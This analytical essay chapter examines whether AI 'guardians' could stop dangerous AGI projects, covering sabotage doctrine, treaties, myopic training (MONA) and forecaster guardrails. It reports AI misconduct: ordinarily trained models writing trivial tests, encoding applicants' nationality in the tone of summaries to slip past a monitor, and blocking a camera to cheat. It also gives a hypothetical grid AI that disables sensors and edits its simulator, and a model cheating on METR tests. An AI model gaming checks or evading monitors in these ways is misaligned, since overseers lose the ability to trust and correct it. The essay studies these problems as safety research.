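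*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) can work only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. A leader who has never heard of the doctrine, or who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy, won't see a large training run as a provocation and will see sabotage of it as an unprovoked attack.

### Would sabotage do more than delay?

Developers watch a training run closely and save copies of the model along the way, so if they notice sabotage, they can go back to the last good copy and continue. If attacks destroyed one week's progress in every four, a 12-month project would take 16 months, which wouldn't stop a determined government. A MIRI author reports that the United States and China often sabotage each other's projects in tabletop exercises, and that he has yet to see spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halt AI development. He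 acknowledges that the sample is small, and players in an exercise risk nothing.

On physical attacks, Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that the largest data centres are too big and hot to hide underground easily, and that an attack on the fragile supply chain for AI chips could block deliveries for months or years. Both claims can be true, because a few large sites may be easy to damage today, but a country that expects an attack can spread its chips over many smaller ones.

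Rehman and colleagues also object that a government loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and suffers the attack. If sabotage would succeed 70% of the time, a rival that carries on still has a 30% chance of success, compared with none if it gives in. The threat of losing the programme therefore won't deter a rival unless the attack would also harm it in some other way. A guardian could threaten the rival's economy or armed forces, but MIRI warns that such threats are much more likely to escalate.

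Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even if the rival doesn't stop. Protecting a project against attack diverts money and effort from research. If governments threaten to attack projects that use a particular method, such as recursion, a rival may choose a safer one. A rival that ignores several small attacks also reveals how determined it is. They want MAIM to delay dangerous development for some years while governments arrange proper inspections, and they don't claim that it would last forever.

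Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States hide, disperse and protect its own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes making AI infrastructure more resilient so that attacks are less attractive. Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, since a government that can't see or reach a project may panic.

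The disagreement depends largely on how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small advances at different speeds in different fields, so that no country would gain control over everyone else at a single moment. In that case, a strike would never make sense, and resilience is the better investment. But if the danger comes from one laboratory whose AI suddenly escapes, a promise not to attack it could be disastrous.

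### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

Governments have decades of experience attacking one another's nuclear programmes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Allied sabotage in Nazi Germany and American cyberattacks on North Korea among the precedents for sabotaging AI. North Korea built nuclear weapons, and Germany, which never did, was far behind the American programme anyway.

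On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Iraq never rebuilt it. In a 2011 article based on Iraqi sources, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to make nuclear weapons but had no dedicated programme to build them. The attack prompted Saddam Hussein to start one in secret.

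Braut-Hegghammer also found that losing the reactor forced Iraq to use a slower and more difficult method. Even so, the secret programme had brought Iraq close to being able to build a bomb by 1991, when the Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended it. Supporters of the strike can argue that Iraq might have succeeded sooner with a working reactor. Nobody can test that claim, yet a guardian would need to make a similar comparison of what would happen with and without a strike before it attacked.

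Stuxnet, a computer worm usually attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. It made them spin at harmful speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. MIRI estimates that it affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Some analysts thought it had delayed Iran by up to two years, but Ivanka Barzashka argued in 2013 that Iran's enrichment capacity had grown during the attack and that Iran had learned to protect its equipment better.

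In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. American intelligence chiefs had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, while Israel's government said the danger was urgent. Even these two allies publicly disagreed about the programme's purpose. A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that the strikes had delayed the programme by a few months. In early July, the Pentagon estimated the delay at one to two years.

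The bombing also made the programme harder to watch. International inspectors had counted about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, not far below weapons grade. After the strikes, Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors, who could no longer check where that uranium was. Estimates of the damage to buildings and centrifuges were therefore a poor guide to how quickly Iran could build a bomb if it decided to.

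A rival could copy its AI project's trained models and research code to another country in hours, which it could not do with centrifuges, so destroying a data centre might leave the most important parts of the project intact. But training a large model takes thousands of chips that the rival may be unable to replace. A strike would therefore do the most good early, while the rival still needed those chips to train its model, but that is also when the guardian would have the weakest evidence that the project was dangerous.

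### When a successful strike does harm

Suppose a rival's project carries a 10% chance of catastrophe if the guardian does nothing. The guardian can attack the project's data centre and is certain to destroy it. The rival then has a 40% chance of giving up, which leaves a 3% risk from other projects, and a 60% chance of starting again in secret, with less outside scrutiny and more haste, which raises the risk to 18%. The overall risk after the strike is 0.4 × 3% + 0.6 × 18%, or 12%, which is higher than if the guardian had done nothing.

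With these figures, the strike reduces the risk only if the chance that the rival restarts its project is below about 47%. If the strike also adds one percentage point of risk by starting a war that ends in catastrophe, the limit falls to 40%. So the guardian has to estimate the rival's reaction fairly accurately, even though it may have faced this rival in a crisis at most once.

Whether a strike lowers the risk can also depend on how people use the delay. If researchers find better safety methods while the rival rebuilds, and the rival adopts them, the risk from the secret project might fall from 18% to 12%. The overall risk after the strike would then be 8.4%, which is lower than the risk of doing nothing. Two strikes that each cause a two-year delay can therefore have opposite effects on the overall risk, and nobody can tell from the damage to the building which strike raised it and which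 lowered it.

A myopic guardian that earned points for destroying forbidden data centres would choose the strike in every version of the example. In principle, a rule writer could correct this by including an estimate of each option's future value in the score, as with the shipments at the port. But officials could check the port estimates against hundreds of past arrests, while for data centres they would have only a handful of nuclear cases, about which experts still disagree.

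### Defending instead of attacking

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, doubts that a guardian who avoided these difficulties by leaving the rival's project alone could defend everyone against whatever it produced. People may not trust a helpful AGI enough to give it the authority and resources it would need, while an out-of-control AGI doesn't have to wait for permission. Byrnes also thinks attack may be easier than defence in important areas, in which case good defensive AI could lose to a reckless opponent that is no more capable.

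Barten and Martin trace part of the disadvantage to the law. They consider what a defensive AI could legally do in different institutions:

- An AI run by a security company could protect its clients' computers but do little beyond them.
- A police AI could act once an attacker broke the law, but only within its own country.
- A military AI could act abroad, at the risk of starting a war.
- An AI run by a secret service could act covertly, but other countries might still retaliate if they found out.

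An unaligned AI could break into servers, steal money and hire people to help it. Defenders also have advantages, such as money, staff, public trust and help from the authorities. Barten and Martin conclude that it is uncertain which side has the advantage overall. They rely on thought experiments, since nobody has yet fought off an AI capable of taking over the world.

Several layers of protection can help defenders a lot. If three independent safeguards against a laboratory-made virus each stop 80% of attempts, fewer than 1% get past all three. But an attacker who can choose between different kinds of attack needs only one that works. If defenders have a 95% chance of stopping every attack in each of five areas, such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and the outcomes are independent, they have about a 77% chance of succeeding in all five.

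If defence fails, a guardian has to act before a dangerous AI exists. Byrnes considers forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, or letting a friendly AGI act without human correction. Both would give the guardian much more power. Some writers accept this and call for a pivotal act, a single large intervention meant to end the danger. Byrnes's argument implies that limits meant to keep a guardian safe could make it lose to a fast and unscrupulous opponent.

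### Could a treaty make the response automatic?

MIRI proposes drawing the red line much earlier, at a point inspectors can measure. Governments would agree to limit the manufacture of advanced chips or the number of chips in one place, without waiting for signs of recursion. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2023 that countries agree to stop developing the most advanced AI and be willing to destroy a "rogue datacenter" by airstrike. A draft agreement that MIRI researchers published in 2025 would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and let members use sabotage or force as a last resort.

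This would remove the need to judge how close the project was to superintelligence and whether its AI was unaligned, because breaking the limit would be enough to justify action. The treaty could also solve the circular problem that MIRI found in MAIM by making it a violation to refuse inspectors. A guardian could then act on the refusal, which is easy to see, without having to prove what was happening inside the site, though it would still have to know that the site existed.

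Under a treaty with automatic triggers, members might stop selling chips to a site's owner once the site has refused inspectors for seven days, cut off the owner's cloud services and bank accounts after 30 days, and disable the site by force after 60. Each response is grade 0, since it requires only a calendar and a record of the refusal. The treaty's drafters supplied the foresight when they worked out what would persuade most owners to give in before day 60.

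Automatic responses could make a threat more credible by leaving less room for hesitation. But the members would still have to carry out the attack, and a rival might not believe that they would attack a nuclear power over a locked door. Suppose the rival values finishing the project at 100 and being attacked before it finishes at −200. It will carry on if it thinks the chance of an attack is below one in three. Members could remove the rival's doubt by building a machine that attacked on its own, as a nuclear power might automate its retaliation, but then nobody could stop it after a false alarm.

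The response might also be out of proportion. A few hundred chips can exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, so a university that miscounts its chip-hours breaks the same limit as a government racing to build a superintelligence. The treaty could list exceptions and lighter penalties, but rivals would then try to look like universities. If the treaty instead leaves the decision to a council, the council must again judge what the project is for and how its owner will respond.

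False alarms would be a serious problem even with good monitoring. If a treaty covers 5,000 large data centres and inspectors wrongly report a violation at 0.2% of them each year, there will be ten false reports a year. That many errors would be tolerable if each report led only to a second inspection, but not if it led to a missile strike. Even if a second test were required before any attack and caught nine in ten of these errors, there would still be one wrongful attack a year on average. A hostile state could also fake evidence to provoke an attack on its enemy.

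A treaty can automate the early responses, such as demanding an inspection or suspending chip sales, because members can reverse them. Using force requires a decision at the time, as the draft agreement's phrase "last resort" implies, since somebody has to judge whether the other options have failed. Apart from enforcement, MIRI's approach has another large drawback, because early limits would delay useful AI along with dangerous AI.

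### Which steps need foresight

| Step | Grade | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the rule | 4 | Persuading rival governments to accept limits, inspections and penalties |
| Noticing a case | 0 for a refused inspection; 1 for registered chips; 3 for a hidden project | Recording the refusal; adding up chips and hours; working out where a rival would hide |
| Judging it | 3, or 1 if a treaty sets a measurable limit | Estimating the project's progress and aims; comparing a total with the limit |
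| Responding | 0 for suspending chip sales; 4 for sabotage or force | Following a schedule; predicting how the rival, its allies and other laboratories will react over years |
| Revising the rule | 3, or 4 if every member must agree | Finding new ways around the limit; negotiating changes |

Planning a response requires looking much further ahead than the response itself lasts. The raid on Osirak took a few hours, but judging it required looking at least ten years ahead. People also need time to make that judgement. In the earlier example, governments took 14 of their 51 days to decide, and faster monitoring could shorten only the 30 days they spent on detection. If a recursion took two weeks, people would have to decide before it began, when they knew least about the project.

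## Can a short-sighted system do work that needs foresight?

If a rival could build a superintelligence in two weeks, people might be too slow to plan a response, and the guardian would have to plan it instead. But a guardian that plans far ahead has reasons to resist correction and gather power. A short-sighted one would be a safer choice if it could do the same work. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks it couldn't, while Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, who argued with him about it online in 2021, thinks it could.

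During the argument, a commenter restated Yudkowsky's position as two claims:

- A good pivotal act, which would end the danger of a catastrophic AI in one go, probably requires foresight.
- A myopic system can't solve a hard problem that requires foresight.

Hubinger agreed that a pivotal act requires foresight, but denied that this rules out a myopic system.

### Why Yudkowsky thinks prevention needs a planner

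Yudkowsky expects the code for AGI to spread. He thinks that within three months to two years, too many people would have a system that could destroy the world if they made it intelligent enough. Somebody would have to prevent this in that time, which he thinks would take an extraordinary feat.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, summarised the next step of the argument later that year. A plan that changes the world a great deal will run into obstacles, and the planner has to anticipate them and find ways around them, or the plan will soon fail. A long list of shallow rules of thumb is unlikely to be enough. Developers keep selecting more capable AI systems, so they will eventually select systems that plan in this general way. Selecting for ability doesn't ensure that the plans have good aims, and most aims give a planner some reason to survive and gain power.

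The MIRI researchers Peter Barnett and Jeremy Gillen similarly argued in 2024 that an AI that can finish long, unfamiliar tasks must keep working towards the result when something unexpected happens. They added that an AI that does this well may also work around people who try to stop it.

### How a myopic system could look ahead

Hubinger proposes training a myopic system to give the answers that a wise, far-sighted adviser would give. The system's score for each answer depends only on how closely that answer matches the adviser's. If the adviser would recommend a thirty-year plan, the system recommends it too, although its score doesn't depend on whether the plan succeeds.

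The adviser could be an imaginary organisation called HCH, in which a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies. Nobody could run it, so the AI would have to predict its answers. Hubinger thinks HCH would be safe but probably not capable enough, and suggests using its judgement to choose among AI-generated hypotheses.

Critics asked how a myopic system could reason about distant consequences. Hubinger replied that it would use deduction, prediction and search, like any other system. In his view, myopia matters because it removes the incentive to deceive. A system that deceives its overseers now to gain something later must value what happens later.

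The main objection is that this only moves the foresight elsewhere, as the rule writer did at the port by putting future values into a score. If HCH supplies the foresight, HCH is the part that could be dangerous. One critic, giving his understanding of Yudkowsky's view, argued that a faithful imitation of a far-sighted planner would copy any tendency to deceive along with the planning, and that an imitation too crude to copy the deception would probably fail to copy the planning as well.

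Hubinger answered that developers should choose an adviser who wouldn't deceive them. Another commenter imagined a trustworthy man called Bob, whose simulated brain runs a million times faster than normal. In one year, Bob would have a million years to think of a way to save the world. Yudkowsky replied that developers won't be able to copy Bob that well until many years after some other AI has ended the world. He thinks imperfect copies would kill everyone if they did enough work to matter.

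Hubinger accepted this as an objection to plain imitation. A model that behaves like Bob in training may have other goals that happen to produce the same behaviour. He wants a model that actually tries to imitate its adviser, with a goal that concerns only its own outputs. Yudkowsky asked what would stop such a model from seizing more computers to imitate the adviser better. Hubinger thinks it would have no reason to, because its goal would not refer to the state of the world. He conceded that some problems remained and that how to train such a model was a separate question.

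Hubinger is right that a system can predict the future without caring about it, just as a meteorologist can forecast a flood without wanting one. But his proposal needs a source of good long-term advice, and neither he nor Yudkowsky had a system on which to test whether training could copy that advice safely.

### Help that needs less planning

Richard Ngo, who debated Yudkowsky the same year, thinks AI could give decisive help without being much of an agent, that is, a system that has large-scale aims and can pursue them over long periods. He expects AI systems to become far better than people at understanding the world, and at tasks such as alignment research (work on giving AI the right goals), before they become far better at seeking power. People could then use the research to build a safer AI. Ngo also suggested that an AI could describe a plan and leave people to carry it out.

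Yudkowsky rejects both suggestions. He thinks an AI good enough at alignment research to save the world would be dangerous because of the power of its work, whatever method it used. Leaving people to carry out the AI's plan doesn't help much if they can't understand it. His example is a design for microscopic machines that specifies the positions of trillions of atoms, with far too many instructions for anyone to check. He thinks a plan simple enough to be harmless would also be too weak to matter.

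He also accuses optimists of switching examples, picturing their AI designing microscopic factories when asked whether it is powerful and giving a mathematician a hint when asked whether it is safe. It is fair to require that any proposed guardian be both safe and useful while doing the same task.

Shah agrees that high-impact plans require searching for ways to reach an outcome, but he is more hopeful. He argues that a plan people have to carry out can cause extinction only if it is too complicated for them to see where it leads. The AI would therefore have to be more intelligent to be dangerous, perhaps more intelligent than a pivotal act requires. He also expects AI to improve gradually as its rules of thumb become less shallow, while he thinks Yudkowsky expects a sharper change.

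Another participant pointed out that there must be some range of ability in which an AI is better than people at alignment research but can't yet perform a pivotal act. Nobody knows how wide that range is. AI systems could help researchers a lot if they take five years to cross it, but the help would come too late if they cross it in a month.

### Leaving the long view to people

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed in 2019 that developers could provide very advanced AI as a collection of services. Each service would do a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a component, with limited time and resources. People would combine the services to do larger tasks, and no single system would need an open-ended goal.

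The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman similarly argued in 2022 that the further ahead anyone looks, the more chance events limit what extra intelligence can achieve. An AI may therefore have a huge advantage over people in a task that takes an hour but a smaller one in planning a decade. People who use short-horizon AI for the short tasks and make the long-term decisions themselves might then keep up with an AI that does both.

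This fits duties such as maintaining a list of dangerous DNA, where officials have months to decide what should change. It is less convincing when an opponent acts in minutes. The people in charge would also depend on their AI systems for information. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned in 2019 that AI agents may learn to make their work look good to evaluators when it isn't. If twenty services learn to write reassuring reports, the person combining their work will plan badly, even though none of them plans ahead.

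Participants in the 2021 discussion raised another problem with combining short-sighted parts. If the parts together reliably produce far-reaching plans, the combination is a far-sighted planner, even if each part is short-sighted. Drexler's proposal avoids this if people do the combining. If they hand that job to another AI to save time, the combination may have the same dangers as a single far-sighted planner.

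### Rewarding a forecast instead of the outcome

MONA, the Google DeepMind method of training AI to look only one step ahead, tests part of Hubinger's idea. Shah is its senior author. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the method works as follows:

1. The agent takes one action, such as writing a set of tests for a computer program.
2. An overseer, who may be a person or another AI, scores the action. The score can include a forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task.
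3. Training adjusts the agent to raise that score. Whatever happens later has no effect on the score for this action.
4. The agent takes its next action, and the overseer scores it in the same way.

Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits each action with the rewards that follow it, so an early action can earn credit by making later cheating easier. Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three experiments, giving both kinds of agent the same rewards.

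In the first experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned up to one point for correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem well, and up to one point for a program that passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very easy tests, such as ones where the correct answer was always the same. Its programs scored well on those tests but badly on better tests that the researchers had kept back. With MONA, the model scored lower in training but wrote better programs.

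Suppose thorough tests and easy tests both earn 0.9 points for correctness, but the program then earns 0.6 on the thorough tests and 1.0 on the easy ones. Ordinary training credits the test-writing step with 1.5 points for thorough tests and 1.9 for easy ones, so it favours easy tests. MONA credits both with 0.9, so it favours neither unless the overseer rewards thoroughness.

In the second experiment, the model summarised each loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone whether to approve the loan. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A separate AI monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

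With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries. One applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary described her finances as sound when the application listed her as Welsh, but described her as having almost no money to spare when the only difference was that it listed her as English. The monitor rarely flagged a problem, but the model's decisions were more accurate than they could have been without using nationality. The model trained with MONA was about as accurate as it could be without using nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

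The third experiment was a simple game in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with the second box and then push in both. The agent earned one point per box and lost 0.01 points per move, so cheating raised its score if it took fewer than 100 extra moves. The fully short-sighted agent never learned to cheat, whereas agents trained over longer horizons did. The overseer's forecasts didn't have to be very accurate. Even after adding a lot of random error to them, Farquhar and colleagues could find a horizon long enough for the agent to do the job and short enough to prevent cheating.

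The source of the forecast matters more. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers scored each summary by how well a fixed copy of the model decided when given it. The agent again learned to hide nationality in its summaries, because doing so improved the copy's decisions. A prediction market on each summary's success could fail in the same way, since traders might spot the hidden nationality and bet on a high score.

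MONA can also stop an agent from learning good actions whose value its overseer doesn't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, a program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. The move looked like a mistake to experts, who understood only later that it was brilliant. An overseer would have given it a low score, so an agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. MONA can't prevent cheating that takes a single step either, such as writing a program that recognises the test questions and prints the expected answers, so each step has to be too small to do unacceptable harm.

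In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for AI systems of the time, because monitoring could still catch most cheating. But they warned against using a monitor's results as rewards in ordinary training. For example, an agent that loses points whenever a scanner finds malicious code may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it.

The MONA experiments show that a system trained to look one step ahead can do useful work that takes several steps. They support Hubinger on that point, but only for two-step tasks and a small game, with overseers who already knew what good work looked like. They also support the objection that something else has to supply the foresight, since in MONA the overseer does.

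### A forecaster with no stake in the result

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes separating forecasting from acting altogether. Its "Scientist AI" would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. One use would be as a guardrail for another AI that does pursue goals. The Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the other AI's proposed action breaks a safety rule under at least one plausible interpretation, and block the action if that chance is too high. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch. The forecaster estimates the likely benefits and harms, and ordinary code compares them with limits that people set beforehand.

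This forecaster would predict distant consequences, including what deceptive people would do, so it would not be short-sighted. But like Hubinger's myopic system, it would have no preference about which consequences occur. Bengio and colleagues propose several ways to keep it from developing one. It would start afresh with every question, so it couldn't carry a plan from one to the next. It would also answer some questions on the assumption that nobody will see the answer, so it couldn't influence events by making a self-fulfilling prediction. A DNA screener that starts afresh each time would need a separate database to total orders over months.

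They acknowledge that goals could still emerge. If someone asks for a plan instead of a probability, the most likely successful plan may resemble one from an agent that pursues the goal, including the tendency to seek power. A guardrail that only approves or rejects other people's plans avoids some of this risk, but someone else then has to do the planning.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give a more mathematical argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their guardrail compares the odds of harm if the AI acts with the odds if it does nothing. If the chance of harm is 1% without the action and 5% with it, the odds rise about fivefold, from 1:99 to 5:95. A guardrail that allows at most a doubling would therefore block the action.

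They then prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous forecaster. To cause a catastrophe through the guardrail, a forecaster would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such forecasters are very rare among possible forecasters, and that training never rewards a forecast for its effects on the world, so it doesn't favour them. As a simplified example, if a catastrophe required 20 independent underestimates, each with a 10% chance, the chance of all 20 would be 1 in 10²⁰.

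The proof doesn't cover errors caused by too little data or computing power, or people who misuse an accurate forecast. This matters for a guardian because some decisions depend on a single forecast. If there is a 10% chance of a bad estimate, that one error could be enough to approve a disastrous missile strike. The proposal also depends on a system that separates facts about the world from claims people have made. The paper describes what that system must do but doesn't provide one.

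### When a fixed goal leads to catastrophe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give Yudkowsky's worry a mathematical form in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They study an AI whose reward depends only on outcomes and whose designers fix that reward in advance. They prove that, under certain conditions, such an AI, if capable enough, will cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an enormous amount of information about what they want.

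One example is an AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on having few power cuts and passing simulated safety tests. Most power cuts happen because sensors shut down equipment to protect it, so the AI makes the sensors less sensitive. It then changes the simulator so that the software still passes. Power cuts become rarer until the whole grid fails. A less capable AI would do much less damage, because it wouldn't know how to do any of this.

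In the simplest version of their model, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. The designers write down their preferences before they know which outcomes the AI will be able to reach. If each outcome has a probability p of being reachable, the designers need to have identified roughly 1/p safe outcomes to expect that the AI can reach one of them. If a share s of all outcomes is safe, and the designers want the AI to reach a safe one with probability at least v, the information they must supply is at least

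(1/p) × [v log₂(v/s) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − s))] bits.

With s = 1% and v = 50%, the part in square brackets is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the designers need at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which a large company could supply. The requirement becomes impossible to meet only if safe outcomes are far rarer, as Marklund and colleagues think they are. In their software example, specifying one outcome could take terabytes, and the designers might need millions or billions of them.

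The model also assumes that knowing whether one outcome is safe reveals nothing about the others. Real preferences are more regular, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike most of them. Marklund and colleagues prove a similar result for an AI that can generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. They argue that this ability may not help much, because similar outcomes are often reachable or unreachable together. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work.

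They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little the designers communicate, there is some reward and some limited amount of optimisation with which an AI does better than one that knows nothing about the world or its designers' wishes. The proof doesn't show how to find that amount, or that such an AI could stop a rival's project. Designers might also avoid the problem by correcting the AI's goal as it works, but whether this would prevent a catastrophe is an open question.

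The theorem covers rewards for outcomes, so it doesn't directly apply to a system that developers reward for following a rule correctly. It also doesn't show that every deployed AI pursues a fixed goal. Developers usually stop training early and freeze the model, and Marklund and colleagues leave open when a frozen model is safe.

A later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), proposes measuring harm against what would happen if nobody deployed the AI. Its scale runs from that outcome down to a world whose course has nothing to do with what people want. If the first is worth 100 and the second 0, an AI that knocks over a vase might leave the world at 99.99, which is harmful but hardly catastrophic. An AI that leaves it at 10 has destroyed 90% of that value. The no-AI baseline is useful for guardians because it includes the dangers people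 already face without one.

### Two duties compared

In DNA screening, the people who maintain the list of dangerous sequences supply most of the foresight. A designer could reward the screener for applying the list correctly rather than for outcomes. A screener rewarded for few reported incidents might learn to underreport them, much as the grid software made its sensors less sensitive.

MONA suggests how to train an assistant for the harder job of investigating customers. Reviewers know what a good investigation looks like, so they could score each question the assistant asks by how useful they expect the answer to be. If they instead rewarded it whenever the final decision turned out well, it might learn to slant its summaries to influence the reviewers, as the loan model did. Yudkowsky's argument is weak here because the assistant doesn't have to invent a plan that its reviewers couldn't.

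Stopping a rival's AI project is different because nobody has a reliable plan to copy. To train a guardian with MONA, officials would have to forecast, from the same handful of nuclear cases, whether sabotaging a laboratory today would make the world safer in ten years. The guardian would learn to do what the officials considered wise, even where they were mistaken. Smaller steps would help with the early, reversible responses, but a missile strike is a single step that can do unacceptable harm.

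A Scientist AI could improve the officials' forecasts, but they would still have to decide how much risk to accept. In the earlier example, a strike on a data centre raised the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 12%. That raises the odds by about 23%, so a guardrail that blocks actions only when they double the odds would allow the strike. A stricter guardrail would block it unless the forecaster expected researchers to use the delay to bring the risk down to 8.4%. The decision would then depend on a hard-to-check forecast of what researchers would achieve during the delay.

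Yudkowsky's claim is more persuasive for interdiction. If the work requires a plan that no person can produce or check, some part of the system has to do the planning, and calling another part myopic doesn't make the planner safe.

### Does prevention have to be a single act?

Yudkowsky's conclusion that the world needs a far-sighted AI also depends on his claim that prevention requires a pivotal act. Many catastrophes can be prevented without one. Airliners avoid one another through millions of separate commands, and a DNA supplier may refuse dangerous orders for decades without ending the danger. People can divide such work into small steps, correct the rules between steps, and leave each step to a system that doesn't plan.

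The case for a single act is strongest for unaligned AI, because one failure anywhere might be enough to cause a catastrophe. But an AI needn't carry out the act. Governments could limit chips and inspect data centres, as MIRI proposes, with people doing the long-term planning. In the earlier debate, Ngo was more hopeful than Yudkowsky that people would agree not to use the riskiest systems, and Shah expected at least some such agreement. Negotiating one would take years, so it would be of little use if the danger is months away.

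How much risk to accept from a far-sighted guardian depends on how dangerous the world is without one. Suppose a far-sighted guardian would cut the existing risk of catastrophe by 80% but has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe itself, while a short-sighted one would cut the existing risk by 20% and add none. With invented levels of existing risk, the results are:

| Risk with no guardian | Risk with a short-sighted guardian | Risk with a far-sighted guardian |
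|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 21.6% |
| 50% | 40% | 28% |

If the existing risk is 10%, the far-sighted guardian is much worse than the short-sighted one. At 50%, it is better, although it still leaves a terrible risk. With these assumptions, the two are equally good when the existing risk is about 31%. Someone who expects a catastrophe by default, as Yudkowsky does, may therefore want a powerful planner and insist that researchers first learn to make one safe. Someone who thinks the risk is lower has good reason to settle for weaker guardians.

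Bengio and colleagues still partly face this choice. They want to avoid building superintelligent agents until researchers know how to make them safe. But they concede that a safe superintelligent agent may be needed to defend people against a dangerous AI someone else has built, and they hope their forecaster could help researchers find out whether a safe one is possible.

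## How well do current AI systems forecast, plan and keep to rules?

The AI agents available in late 2026 are neither far-sighted guardians nor short-sighted ones. They can finish software projects that would take a person several days, and they forecast news events about as well as the best human forecasters. But AI models have badly misjudged opponents in simulated crises, and current agents break rules too often to replace a fixed test.

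### How long a task can an AI finish?

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, rates a model by its 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines this as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, records how long they take, and has the model attempt each task six times. The model succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the chance of success is 50%.

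The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success also varies a lot between tasks that take people a similar amount of time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

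Horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, but METR (2026) estimated that they have doubled every 89 days since 2024. In a year, a one-hour horizon would grow to about three hours at the first rate and 17 hours at the second.

By mid-2026 METR's tasks were no longer hard enough to measure the best models reliably. METR estimates the task length, in hours of human work, at which a model fails half the time. It put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere between 8.5 and 55. Such estimates require plenty of tasks that the model fails, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. METR now warns that any value above 16 hours is unreliable. It couldn't produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated during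 the tests.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November and covers much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model at the start of the autumn, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

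A guardian would have to succeed much more than half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, all of them very short. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a graph based on 50% success doesn't address reliability at all.

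Agents also do worse on real work than on METR's tidy tasks. In OpenAI's own research, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23% in March 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. That suggests a 50% horizon of roughly three hours, far short of a working week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The 16-minute figure includes his own allowance for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

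### Long tasks without an opponent

Finishing a long software task doesn't require strategic foresight. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's own list of differences between its original tasks and real work. None of those tasks involved other independent agents, and very few punished mistakes. An agent repairing a program can try a fix, see it fail and try again, and the program won't adapt to those attempts as an opponent might.

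Most such tasks therefore need no more than grade 2 foresight (forecasting a process that does not react), no matter how long they take. If an AI can finish a week-long software project, that is weak evidence that it could outwit smugglers, and even weaker evidence that it could plan the sabotage of a rival's laboratory, where the first mistake might start a war.

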